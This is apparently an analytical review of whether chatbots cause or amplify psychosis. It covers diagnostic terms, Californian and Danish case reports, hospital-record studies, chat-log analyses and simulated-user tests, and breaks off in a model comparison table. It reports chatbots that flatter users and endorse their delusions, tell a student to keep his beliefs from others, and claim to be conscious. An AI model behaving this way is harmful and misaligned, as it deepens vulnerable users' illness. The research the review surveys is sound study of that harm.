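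The comparison fails on capacity, because nobody has given healthy volunteers more and more time with a sycophantic chatbot until they became deluded, and nobody should. There is also no agreed measure of dose. Torous suggests in the Harvard Gazette that the danger lies in conversations of thousands of messages, in believing that the chatbot is sentient and perhaps in using voice instead of text, but he bases this on public reports. Augustin and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that sycophancy makes people more certain of what they believe, which gives some support to "amplified" but is far from showing that a chatbot can make a well person psychotic.

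The test of stopping is also difficult because a chatbot's messages stay on the phone and its ideas stay in the user's memory. Methamphetamine, by contrast, has an average half-life of about ten hours, so almost all of a dose has left the body after two days. A delusion could last for months after the final message and still have come from the conversation, so the one-month limit has no obvious equivalent for chatbots.

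Recovery after someone stops using a chatbot doesn't settle the matter either, because other things usually change at the same time. The man who had taken magic mushrooms lost access to ChatGPT in hospital, but the drugs also wore off and he began to sleep. A relapse after they start again is no easier to interpret. According to Augustin and colleagues, the woman Pierre and colleagues treated relapsed when she went back to the chatbot, but she had also stopped taking antipsychotics.

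A doctor could use the criterion about better explanations almost unchanged. It would exclude someone with existing schizophrenia but not someone who merely had a brother with it, since a family history is not an independent psychotic disorder. The manual's use of "induced" can therefore apply to people who were already vulnerable.

On present evidence, "AI-induced psychosis" does not meet the standard psychiatrists set for drug-induced psychosis, mainly because nobody has shown that chatbots can cause psychosis. This is a reason to avoid the term as a diagnosis, but chatbots may still have caused psychosis in some cases.

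### Objections to "induced"

Nielsen and Osler doubt that chatbots are the main cause of these illnesses. They argue that, with so many people using chatbots, we might expect far more cases if chatbots could produce psychosis in healthy people. People who were already vulnerable may also have sought out more intense conversations.

Their argument from numbers is evidence against a common effect but doesn't rule out a rare one. Augustin and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If chatbots caused one extra case of psychosis a year for every 100,000 of them, that would be more than 8,000 people. The ordinary rate is 15 to 100 cases per 100,000, so one more would be very hard to notice without a careful study.

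Bramness and colleagues recounted in a 2012 paper that researchers had once made a similar argument about cannabis, because its use had risen enormously without any observed rise in schizophrenia. Even so, most researchers in the field seemed to agree that cannabis could bring on psychosis in vulnerable people.

Nielsen and Osler's stronger objection is that "induced" is too simple. Modern diagnostic manuals mostly describe symptoms rather than causes, because the causes are usually unknown and complicated. Post-traumatic stress disorder and substance-induced psychosis are exceptions, and even these seem to require some predisposition. At its worst, they write, "AI-induced psychosis" resembles "job loss psychosis", which would caricature how people become ill.

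The comparison with job loss is fair as a point about naming. If a man became psychotic after losing his job, and would have stayed well had he kept it, it would be true that losing the job caused his illness. But "job loss psychosis" would be a bad diagnosis, because it would draw attention away from everything else that made him ill. Unlike a job loss, a chatbot can supply the content of a delusion, so its part is more worth recording, though that doesn't make it the whole explanation.

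Bramness and colleagues argue that the label "substance-induced" encourages services to concentrate on stopping the drug and neglect the psychosis. Patients with other first episodes usually get long-term follow-up, whereas these patients, in the reviewers' impression, often get a short hospital stay and advice to abstain. They suggest thinking of these patients as people with first-episode psychosis who use substances. The equivalent for chatbots would be "first-episode psychosis in a person who uses chatbots", which is too clumsy for a headline but would not imply that stopping chatbot use is enough treatment.

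"Induced" also has an older use in psychiatry. ICD-10 used the term "induced delusional disorder" for *folie à deux*, in which a person with a psychotic illness passes a delusion to someone close to them. Some researchers now describe the chatbot cases as a "technological folie à deux". Nielsen and Osler reply that the AI has no psychosis to pass on. Augustin and colleagues accept the phrase only as a metaphor for how a belief can grow when nobody contradicts it. *Folie à deux* is no longer a separate diagnosis in DSM-5 or ICD-11, so it would be a weak basis for a new one.

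### Objections to "associated"

"Associated" is a weaker claim that avoids these problems, but it can cover pure coincidence. If ChatGPT's weekly users develop psychosis at the ordinary rate, between 120,000 and 800,000 of them will do so every year even if chatbots have no effect. Some will happen to be having long conversations with a chatbot at the time. Under the timing-based definition that valethrum attributes to the Lancet paper, their delusions could count as "AI-associated". The later "co-constructed" definition would exclude them, but only because it includes a causal claim.

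The reply is that a first count can include coincidences. Doctors can record every case that fits the timing, then compare these patients with similar people who don't use chatbots, or who use them just as much and stay well. If they recorded only the cases in which they already believed the chatbot was responsible, they couldn't use the data to test whether it was. Bramness and colleagues make this criticism of the diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis. The diagnosis requires drug use to come first, so the sequence is not evidence that the drug caused the psychosis.

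This reply works only if readers understand "associated" in its weak sense. To a statistician, two things are associated when they occur together more often than they would by chance. Nobody has shown this for chatbots and delusions, so someone who reads "AI-associated delusions" as a statistical finding will overestimate what researchers know.

Doctors can also blur the distinction between "associated" and "caused". *Treatment Response Distinguishes Persistent Type of Methamphetamine Psychosis From Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, a study of prisoners in Japan, introduces "methamphetamine associated psychosis" as another name for psychosis "induced by methamphetamine". If the same happens with AI, "AI-associated delusions" will come to mean delusions caused by AI, the claim that the term's supporters wanted to avoid.

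The other complaint is that "associated" understates companies' responsibility. The word would fit something that was merely present when a person fell ill, so it seems weak for a chatbot that praised an assassination plan or discouraged a patient from taking his medication. The philosophers Nielsen and Osler point out that companies choose a chatbot's tone, its persona and what it remembers, and may do so knowing that flattery and attachment keep people using the product. They think a provocative term may be one of the few ways to hold companies to account where regulation is weak.

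People can criticise a company without settling what caused an illness. "The chatbot discouraged him from taking his antipsychotic" is a serious accusation that anyone with the transcript can check. It is harder to prove that the chatbot induced his psychosis, and the company can respond by pointing to his family history or drug use. A company may also bear responsibility for making an existing illness worse. But most people will see only the label in a headline, and they may well take "associated" to mean "probably unrelated", which is no more accurate than "induced".

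## Clinical evidence on new illness and worsened illness

Psychiatrists disagree about whether a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic. When John Torous began to read about "AI psychosis", he expected a wave of new patients at his clinic in Boston, but he told the Harvard Gazette that it never came. He says AI is very rarely the catalyst. Karthik Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no risk factors, but he told UCSF Magazine that "we don't know for sure". Morrin's group leaves the question open. Doctors in California and Denmark have published cases in which, by their account, delusions appeared for the first time during intense chatbot use.

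These positions are closer than they look, and Sarma is one of the Californian authors. A psychosis can be called new if the patient has never had one before. Morrin's group asks about a stricter case, in which the patient also had no vulnerability to psychosis. A doctor can establish that a psychosis is the patient's first by taking a careful history, but no test can establish that the patient had no vulnerability.

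### A relapse after several changes at once

Pierre and colleagues treated the Californian patient, a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been psychotic or manic. She knew how language models work but first used a chatbot after a period on call left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit".

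She asked GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, some ordinary questions and also asked about her brother, a software engineer who had been dead for three years. She wondered whether he had made her an AI copy of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

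Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted both her earlier medicines. She also resumed using ChatGPT, which she named "Alfred". Three months later, after she lost sleep because of air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and had no persistent delusions when she left three days later.

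| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Intense use | Apparently stopped | Intense use |
| Stimulant | Yes | Stopped | Yes |
| Antidepressant | Yes | Tapered | Yes |
| Antipsychotic | No | Yes | No |
| Sleep | Very little | Medicine available for sleep | Little |

Her chatbot use resumed before the relapse, but everything else in the table changed at the same time, so the relapse can't show which change mattered. Stopping an antipsychotic could have been enough to cause it, and so could a stimulant combined with lost sleep. To isolate the chatbot's effect, her doctors would have had to reintroduce it while keeping her medicines and sleep the same, which would be irresponsible with a patient who had just recovered from psychosis.

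Her chat logs are more informative than the timing. Pierre and colleagues conclude from them that ChatGPT clearly helped her delusions to form before she first went into hospital. Before the relapse, she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the possibility that the chatbot's role was "more coincidental than causal". It is also possible that GPT-4o helped to create a belief that later returned without its help.

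Even in the first episode, the idea that her brother might have left something for her to find seems to have come from her. She was already short of sleep when she first typed it, and she said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". Her illness was new in the weaker sense that she had never had psychosis before, but she already had risk factors.

Pierre and colleagues suspect that similar factors went unnoticed in many cases reported in the press. They list undiagnosed mood disorders, recent trauma, cannabis, caffeine, a family history of psychosis and a willingness to indulge in fantasy. Some of these are so common that almost anyone could have one, so a sceptic who counted them all as vulnerability could explain away every case of new illness.

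### A Danish student with no psychiatric history

Drugs complicate other published cases, including the one that Shah and Morrin described. *Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports another, which occurred together with substance-induced psychosis. A preprint from August 2026, written by the patient's psychiatrist and a colleague, describes a Danish man in his twenties who had taken no drugs. He was physically healthy, drank little, and had no personal or family history of mental illness.

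But he was under a lot of strain. He was finishing his master's thesis, a close relative was dying, and both of his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill. A foot injury kept him from his usual exercise.

About three months before he went into hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel the chatbot knew him, and he began to use it much more. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", whose roots went back to the beginning of the universe. He thought he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, connected them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him.

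He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. After he contacted several prominent politicians, his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. He agreed to stay, then tried to leave, and the doctors detained him and injected a sedative. He went home at his own request on the fifth day. He later said he had still been psychotic then but had known what to say to get out.

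Three weeks after he left hospital, doctors found no delusions. At seven months he had no symptoms and was working full-time. He had never taken the antipsychotic that the hospital prescribed.

This case is better evidence for new illness than the Californian one. Neither drugs nor medicines can explain his illness, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. His heavy use of ChatGPT also began about a month before his family first noticed a change, when he was elated and talkative on a trip. He went into hospital eight weeks after that.

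His episode has other possible explanations. His final diagnosis was a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and people often have their first manic episode in their twenties. Many people with bipolar disorder have no close relative with the illness. If he has another episode without a chatbot, the first will look more like the start of bipolar disorder, and seven months is too short to rule out another episode. Stress may also have contributed.

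His heavy use of ChatGPT might have been an early symptom. People who are becoming manic often write and talk far more than usual, and relatives may not notice at first. Uploading a 200-page diary could be a sign of rising energy, or just something a stressed student does with a new tool.

His recovery doesn't settle the matter. He kept writing to ChatGPT in hospital, and it kept confirming his beliefs, yet his symptoms became less intense. This suggests that the chatbot's agreement was not enough to keep them as intense as they had been. But he was also in a calm ward, away from the news and the parliament, and his doctors do not say when he stopped discussing the delusions with ChatGPT.

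The patient is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. His doctors say they agree, which is hard to reconcile with their admission that they don't know what would have happened without it. Their more cautious conclusion, that the case supports a causal role for chatbots, is reasonable.

Even in a case with none of these complications, the chatbot use could be a coincidence, because so many people use chatbots. Case reports can describe in detail what happened to one person, but researchers need to study larger groups to find out whether it happens more often than expected by chance.

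### What hospital records show

Danish researchers looked for such cases in the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). According to a summary by Olisaeloka and colleagues, the notes of 38 patients documented harm from chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and self-harm. Petrova also mentions worsened eating disorders.

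The 38 patients were about one in 1,400 of those in the search. Everyone in the search was already a psychiatric patient, and the count includes harms unrelated to psychosis, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot makes a healthy person psychotic. The doctors who reported the student's case think the 38 patients probably had existing illnesses that chatbots may have made worse.

Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center addressed the question more directly by trying to separate new symptoms from worsened ones. According to Psychiatric News, they began the study after clinicians there saw a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Torous did not see a similar wave in Boston.

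*Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), an article for the Russian science site N + 1, describes how the researchers searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI and kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. They divided the resulting 73 patients, aged 17 to 81, into three groups and checked whether each patient was in a first psychotic episode.

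| What the records showed | Patients | In a first episode |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis linked to chatbot use ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no evidence of AI use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use of AI, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The 28 people with "AI psychosis" were among 215,712 who had received mental health care, or about one in 7,700. With so few cases, chance alone makes this rate uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval (a range of true rates that would fit the data reasonably well) runs from about one in 11,600 to one in 5,300.

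The researchers then assigned each of the 28 cases to one of the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six (21%), a catalyst in three (11%) and a co-author in one.

These results support Torous's view that catalyst cases are rare, but three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Three among 215,712 patients is about one in 72,000, with a confidence interval from roughly one in 350,000 to one in 25,000. Catalyst cases made up 11% of the "AI psychosis" cases, but their share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 28%. It would have been 18% if the researchers had classified two of the amplifier cases as catalyst cases.

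Such changes of judgement are quite possible because a researcher choosing between "amplifier" and "catalyst" has to decide from a doctor's notes whether the patient already had symptoms before using the chatbot. Psychiatric News points out that nobody has clinically validated the rating system and the study covers a single medical centre. A study at a centre with different patients or fuller notes might find a different balance between the two categories.

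AI may not have caused any harm in the six cases in which the chatbot was the object. Like the patient with developing schizophrenia in Torous's example, these people might have become just as ill without a chatbot. If that was true of all six, the researchers found 22 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, not 28.

Of the 28 cases, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, a rate of about one a month, compared with one every four months before. The researchers note that GPT-4o was known for sycophancy, which may help explain the rise. However, chatbot use was also growing quickly, and from mid-2025 the news stories gave doctors a reason to ask about it. Comparing GPT-4o users with users of a less agreeable chatbot over the same months would better test whether GPT-4o contributed.

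### Why a first episode fits both explanations

In the study, 61% of the patients were having a first episode of psychosis, meaning they had never been psychotic before. This figure does not show that chatbots made healthy people ill, because "first episode" describes only a patient's history and does not identify the cause of the illness.

Two hypothetical men of 22 talk to a chatbot every night in May and enter hospital in June with their first clear delusions. One had been growing suspicious since the winter and would have been in hospital by July even without the chatbot, while the other would have stayed well without it. Both are first-episode patients, and their records could look identical unless someone noticed the first man's early suspicion.

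A patient can be in a first episode without being a catalyst case. This was true of at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients in the Vanderbilt ratings, because the researchers identified only three catalysts. Most of the 14 were probably amplifier cases, in which the researchers thought that the symptoms had begun before the chatbot made them worse.

Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, gave Psychiatric News an explanation that fits this. She said that the start of psychosis is "confusing and odd" and that people at this stage are "hungry for answers". They take their strange experiences to a chatbot, which can then make the psychosis worse. On this account, the illness is already developing when the chatbot begins to affect it. The headline of *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) similarly says that first-episode patients may be the "most vulnerable".

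Age may explain some of the difference between the groups. Лищук reports that the patients with "AI psychosis" were significantly younger than the others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that the early stage of many psychotic illnesses falls in adolescence and early adulthood, when people also use generative AI most. It adds that people at higher risk of psychosis are more likely to have problems with their use of digital media. First episodes and heavy chatbot use would therefore often occur together even if neither caused the other.

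Doctors' record-keeping could also exaggerate the difference. When a patient becomes psychotic for the first time, a doctor looks for a cause by asking about drugs, sleep, stress and recent changes. A patient who has had schizophrenia for 20 years may get fewer questions, because the doctor thinks the cause is already clear. Chatbot use would then appear in the notes more often for first-episode patients, even if both groups used chatbots equally.

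Neutral use, by contrast, is more likely to be recorded for patients who have spent years in treatment, because a longer record gives more chances for somebody to mention that they used ChatGPT to find a recipe. That may be one reason why only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. The difference between the groups may be real, but it could also result from what doctors happened to write down, since both groups depend on those notes.

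### Cases missing from the records

Doctors can miss a chatbot's role even when the patient mentions it. The Danish student told the emergency department that some of his ideas had come from conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about delusions and chatbots. The newspaper had looked for Danish cases and found none, so he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full chat log, which changed the doctors' understanding of his illness because they had not realised how grandiose his delusions had been.

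If he had not read the newspaper that day, the hospital would have counted him as a young man who became manic under stress. A researcher searching his notes might have found the word "ChatGPT", but not enough detail to judge how it had affected him.

Patients may also withhold details of their chatbot use. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. A patient who believes that a chatbot has given them a secret mission has good reason not to mention it. Without those details, a doctor can't tell whether the patient's conversations were about everyday matters or delusional beliefs.

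The true rate at Vanderbilt could therefore be much higher than one in 7,700. If doctors recorded chatbot use in only one in ten relevant cases, there would have been 280 patients, or one in 770. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many cases doctors missed.

Some of the missing cases may be among another 28 patients in the study, who had delusions about AI but no evidence in their notes that they used it. Some of them may have been talking to chatbots every day without anyone asking about it. Counting all 28 as "AI psychosis" would double the rate to about one in 3,900 and reduce the share in a first episode from 61% to 45%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the results depend on whether doctors asked patients about chatbot use.

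Undercounting also affects Torous's argument. He says his field generally agrees that patients are not coming to hospital saying "AI caused this". This is good evidence against a large wave of obvious cases, but weaker evidence about what causes individual illnesses. People who are still deluded usually think the chatbot helped them discover the truth, so they are unlikely to name it as the cause of a delusion.

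Sheffield recommends that psychiatrists regularly ask patients how much they use AI and what they use it for. Better records would make case counts more accurate, though recorded cases might rise at first without any rise in illness.

### OpenAI's 0.07%

The largest figure in the debate comes from OpenAI, which can see users' conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a blog post about changes to ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users showed "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", and that 0.01% of messages contained such signs (quoted in Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*). With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

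OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 users is far higher than the 28 patients at Vanderbilt, but the two numbers measure different things. Bergson and colleagues counted patients with a diagnosis whose psychosis seemed linked to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated how many users wrote something that looked like a sign of psychosis or mania, whatever the reason. A woman who has had schizophrenia for ten years and asks ChatGPT how to stop the voices could be included in that estimate, even if the answer helps her.

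The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill, because OpenAI did not compare these users with similar people who don't use it. OpenAI could have found 0.07% even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health, since the DSM's best estimate is that delusional disorder alone affects about 0.2% of the population, nearly three times OpenAI's figure. But many people with psychosis may not mention their symptoms to a chatbot in a particular week, so the 0.07% could still include thousands whom ChatGPT had made ill.

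False alarms could greatly inflate an estimate of something this uncommon. Shah and Morrin warn that OpenAI's use of automated analysis may affect the figure's validity. If 2 in every 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the software wrongly flagged another 5 who were writing a novel, joking or asking about a relative, the result would be 0.07%, but most of the people counted would have shown no such signs. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI calls its numbers rough estimates and says that its risk categories overlap.

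The two percentages also suggest that most of these users were not having the very long conversations described in news stories. If both figures count the same signs, the average flagged user sent only about one flagged message for every seven messages that an ordinary user sends in a week. The typical flagged user can't have sent thousands of flagged messages, though some could have.

### A study that could answer the question

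To find out whether chatbots make people ill, researchers need to start with people who are still well. They could recruit a large group with no history of psychosis, including many who rarely use chatbots. At the start, they would record each person's family history, drug use, sleep, stress and any mild or brief psychotic symptoms. Participants would agree to share their chat logs, and the researchers would interview them every few months for several years.

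Some participants would become heavy users, and a few would become psychotic. The researchers could compare heavy users with people who had a similar risk at the start but used chatbots little or not at all. The doctors making the diagnoses should not know who the heavy users were, since knowing might influence their diagnoses. Regular interviews would show whether unusual beliefs or poor sleep usually came before the heavy use or after it.

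The main obstacle is the sample size needed, because psychosis is uncommon. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 people would normally develop it in a year, which is within the range NIMH cites, and that heavy chatbot use doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need to follow about 47,000 heavy users and 47,000 comparable people for a year. Detecting a smaller increase would require more people.

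A study of people already at high risk of psychosis could be much smaller. If one in ten would normally become psychotic during the study and heavy chatbot use doubled that rate, about 200 people in each group would be enough. Such a study could show whether chatbots bring on or hasten psychosis in vulnerable people. That may be the more urgent question for doctors, but the study could not show whether chatbots can do the same to people with no known vulnerability, which is what Morrin's group wants to know.

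Sarma and his colleagues are inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatric clinics to share their chat logs, and will compare the logs with what they know about each patient's mental health. According to UCSF, Stanford researchers are also involved. The logs may show whether strange beliefs appeared before or after the chatbot encouraged them. But because the study only includes people who are already patients, it can't show how often similar users stay well.

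Even a large study that follows healthy people would leave some doubt about whether chatbot use causes illness, because people choose how much they use a chatbot. Someone who is lonely or beginning to sleep badly may use one more and may also be more likely to fall ill. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

A randomised trial would solve this problem. Assigning healthy people to a chatbot that encourages delusions would be unethical, but a company could test a new safeguard, such as a version that questions grandiose claims or suggests a break late at night, by giving it to a random half of its users a few months early. If fewer people in that half developed psychosis, that would be strong evidence that the older version had caused some of the illness. Researchers would need users' consent to link their accounts to medical records, because chats alone could be misleading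 if a more cautious chatbot only led people to write less about their delusions. They would also need the company's cooperation, since only the company controls which version each user gets.

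## What chat logs and simulated users show about amplification

Nobody has yet run such a trial. Some researchers have instead analysed the chat logs of people who became deluded, and others have had a language model play a vulnerable user, which puts no patient at risk.

### How a conversation could strengthen a delusion

Augustin and colleagues describe a possible "amplification spiral", a name they took from people who say they have been through one. They think it may arise when three features of chatbots combine. A man who is sleeping badly might, for example, tell a chatbot that car number plates seem to contain "signals".

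The chatbot mirrors the user's language, which Augustin and colleagues call linguistic alignment. It starts using his word "signals", so his odd idea now has a name they both use. One of their examples is a man who panicked because he could not reach "Xia", the romantic partner he believed he had found in Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini usually wrote at length, but this time it answered in short sentences like his own, such as "I am right here."

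The chatbot also builds new content around what the user has told it, which they call "hyperpersonalized generation". If he has mentioned his dead father, it might find the father's birthday in a number plate. The man who had ChatGPT scan a food receipt for hidden messages also angered his mother by switching off a printer they shared. ChatGPT reportedly suggested that she was reacting like "someone protecting a surveillance asset".

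The chatbot's reply affirms the idea without raising the possibility that the plates mean nothing. The man returns with more plates, and the chatbot's next reply is based on a conversation that now contains both his claims and its own. The exchange can go on all night because the chatbot doesn't get bored or worried the way a friend eventually would.

Augustin and colleagues offer the spiral as a hypothesis. They have some evidence for each feature separately, but nobody has shown that the three combine to produce delusions. They also accept that the spiral alone can't explain why most users stay well.

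In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) call a similar loop "bidirectional belief amplification" and pay more attention to the user's part in it. People prefer information that fits what they already believe, so a user may come back to a chatbot because it agrees with them. The user's attachment to the chatbot can grow along with the delusion.

To test whether a chatbot and its user can amplify each other's paranoia, researchers simulated 300 short conversations about a worrying event at work, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing the user and another the chatbot. Paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, to imitate how a chatbot might behave after a long conversation. The simulation therefore shows that mutual amplification can happen when a chatbot behaves this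 way, but not how often real chatbots do.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) was the largest analysis of delusional conversations with chatbots as of June 2026, according to Augustin and colleagues. The Stanford-led team collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had reported psychological harm, or whose families had reported it. Among messages where the researchers could identify the model, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o.

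About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, and about half involved the belief that the AI was sentient. A chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics led one user to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. Another user showed the chatbot articles that contradicted its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something suppressed.

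For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such episodes. Some had also taken part in the log study, and Moore and colleagues report that their accounts match the logs.

There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers had a language model check each one against a list of 28 behaviours. Accounts of the results differ because their percentages are based on different sets of messages.

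| What the software looked for | Rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of sycophancy | More than 70% | Chatbot messages |
| Any sign of delusion | More than 45% | All messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | Chatbot messages |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | User messages |

These averages weight each participant equally, so the three people who account for 57% of the messages don't dominate the results. The paper's introduction puts sycophancy at more than 80%, but the chart it refers to gives more than 70%.

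The 45% figure includes any message in which the chatbot implied that it had feelings, talked about "awakening" or overstated its abilities, so it does not mean that nearly half the messages were delusional. A promise to keep working on a screenplay overnight could count. The sycophancy category is also broad, since it includes summarising what the user has just said, which good therapists do too.

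Human raters checked 560 of the labels and agreed with 78% of them, but agreement was much lower for some categories. The software found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages, but most raters agreed with only 4 of the 13 such labels they checked. Most raters agreed with 17 of the 24 labels for endorsing a delusion, so the rates for that category are more trustworthy, though the sample was small.

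Chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. This fits Thomas Pollak's impression that the AI often supplies much of a delusion's content first. But chatbots tend to write longer messages than users, which gives them more room to say something delusional.

The study has no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well. The researchers also left out logs without signs of delusion. If ChatGPT was just as sycophantic with users who stayed well, the sycophancy rate would not explain why these 19 people became deluded.

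Delusional conversations seem to be rare among users in general. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 showed severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That analysis used a different measure and chatbot, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the Stanford figures.

In the logs, conversations also lasted more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romantic replies may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a chatbot are also more likely to declare love and to keep typing.

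### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used the logs of the same 19 people to investigate how users and chatbots each contributed to the delusional talk. In its statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion raises the odds that later messages will do the same, and this effect fades with time. The model fitted the logs much less well when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

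The table gives the half-life of each kind of influence, the number of turns before half the effect of one message fades. The last column gives the average influence over all the conversations as a multiple of the odds.

| Influence | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
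| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but that effect faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's effect on itself was the largest on average. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, as one would expect from a model that bases each reply on the whole conversation.

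This suggests that making chatbots less eager to agree with users may not be enough. Mehta and colleagues want developers to test whether a chatbot can recover after it has already said something harmful. Starting a new conversation might work better for a user than arguing in the old one, provided the chatbot's memory doesn't carry over.

The model shows that earlier messages help to predict later ones, but this can't prove that the chatbot changed anyone's mind. If a user was becoming manic anyway, the chatbot's messages could predict the user's later messages without affecting the user's beliefs.

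The labelling could also have exaggerated the chatbot's influence. The software used the three preceding messages to interpret each message. If a chatbot had just told a user they were chosen, the reply "yes, exactly" might count as endorsing a delusion, although the same reply to a recipe would not. The labels also do not measure conviction, since a person can mention a belief more often without holding it more firmly.

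Despite these problems, the result is evidence that chatbots do more than echo their users. If they only echoed them, adding the chatbot's influence on the user should not have improved the model so much.

### Simulated users

Simulations allow comparisons that the logs do not. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues created simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group came from 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group came from 18,596 people who posted about subjects such as cooking and engineering and had not posted in the mental health forums. The researchers matched the groups on writing style, topics and how much people posted.

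The researchers gave a small version of GPT-5 five old posts from each person and told it to reply in the same style. Each simulated user then talked for 34 turns with GPT-5, LLaMA-8B or Qwen-8B. Another program gave every message a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1, based on how closely it resembled posts from the mental health forums.

In the group based on those forums, the score rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three models, while in the comparison group it fell slightly. The score rose fastest in conversations about whether reality is fake or a simulation, which Eugene Torres had asked ChatGPT about.

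The researchers repeated the conversations with the first group, but told the chatbot the user's latest score before each reply. This time, the scores fell by almost 0.02 per turn. In one example, a user believed a website's moderators were targeting him. Without the score, the chatbot called this alarming and asked whether he had noticed "other patterns" that suggested they were watching him. With the score, it told him it could not confirm what the moderators intended and offered to explain how moderation works.

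This second comparison is more useful because the simulated users were the same and only the instructions to the chatbot differed. The comparison between the two groups is harder to interpret because one group began with unusual experiences, while the other began with everyday subjects and so had little delusional talk for a chatbot to amplify.

The simulated users are also language models and share the chatbot's tendency to go along with the conversation. A model playing a paranoid man may drop his suspicions after a few calm replies, whereas a real delusion, by definition, resists contrary evidence. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how easily a chatbot worsens delusions and how easily a more careful one eases them.

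The score measures language, and Shimgekar and colleagues do not claim to have measured belief or illness. Some of the forums were also about conditions that need not involve delusions. People with depersonalisation, for example, feel detached or unreal but usually know that this is only a feeling.

### Five models in the same long conversation

In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher instead of a model played the user, "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that the world was a computer simulation. Lee talked to GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns in September 2025, and it went along with his belief. By the end it had taken the name "Anima" and claimed to be conscious.

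On 16 December 2025, the researchers gave this transcript to five models as if each had written the chatbot's side of it. They then sent new messages in which Lee proposed, for example, to stop his medication or cut off his family. They repeated the test with only the first 50 turns and with no transcript. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety, without knowing which model had written it.

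| Model | Released | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.91 | 0.33 |
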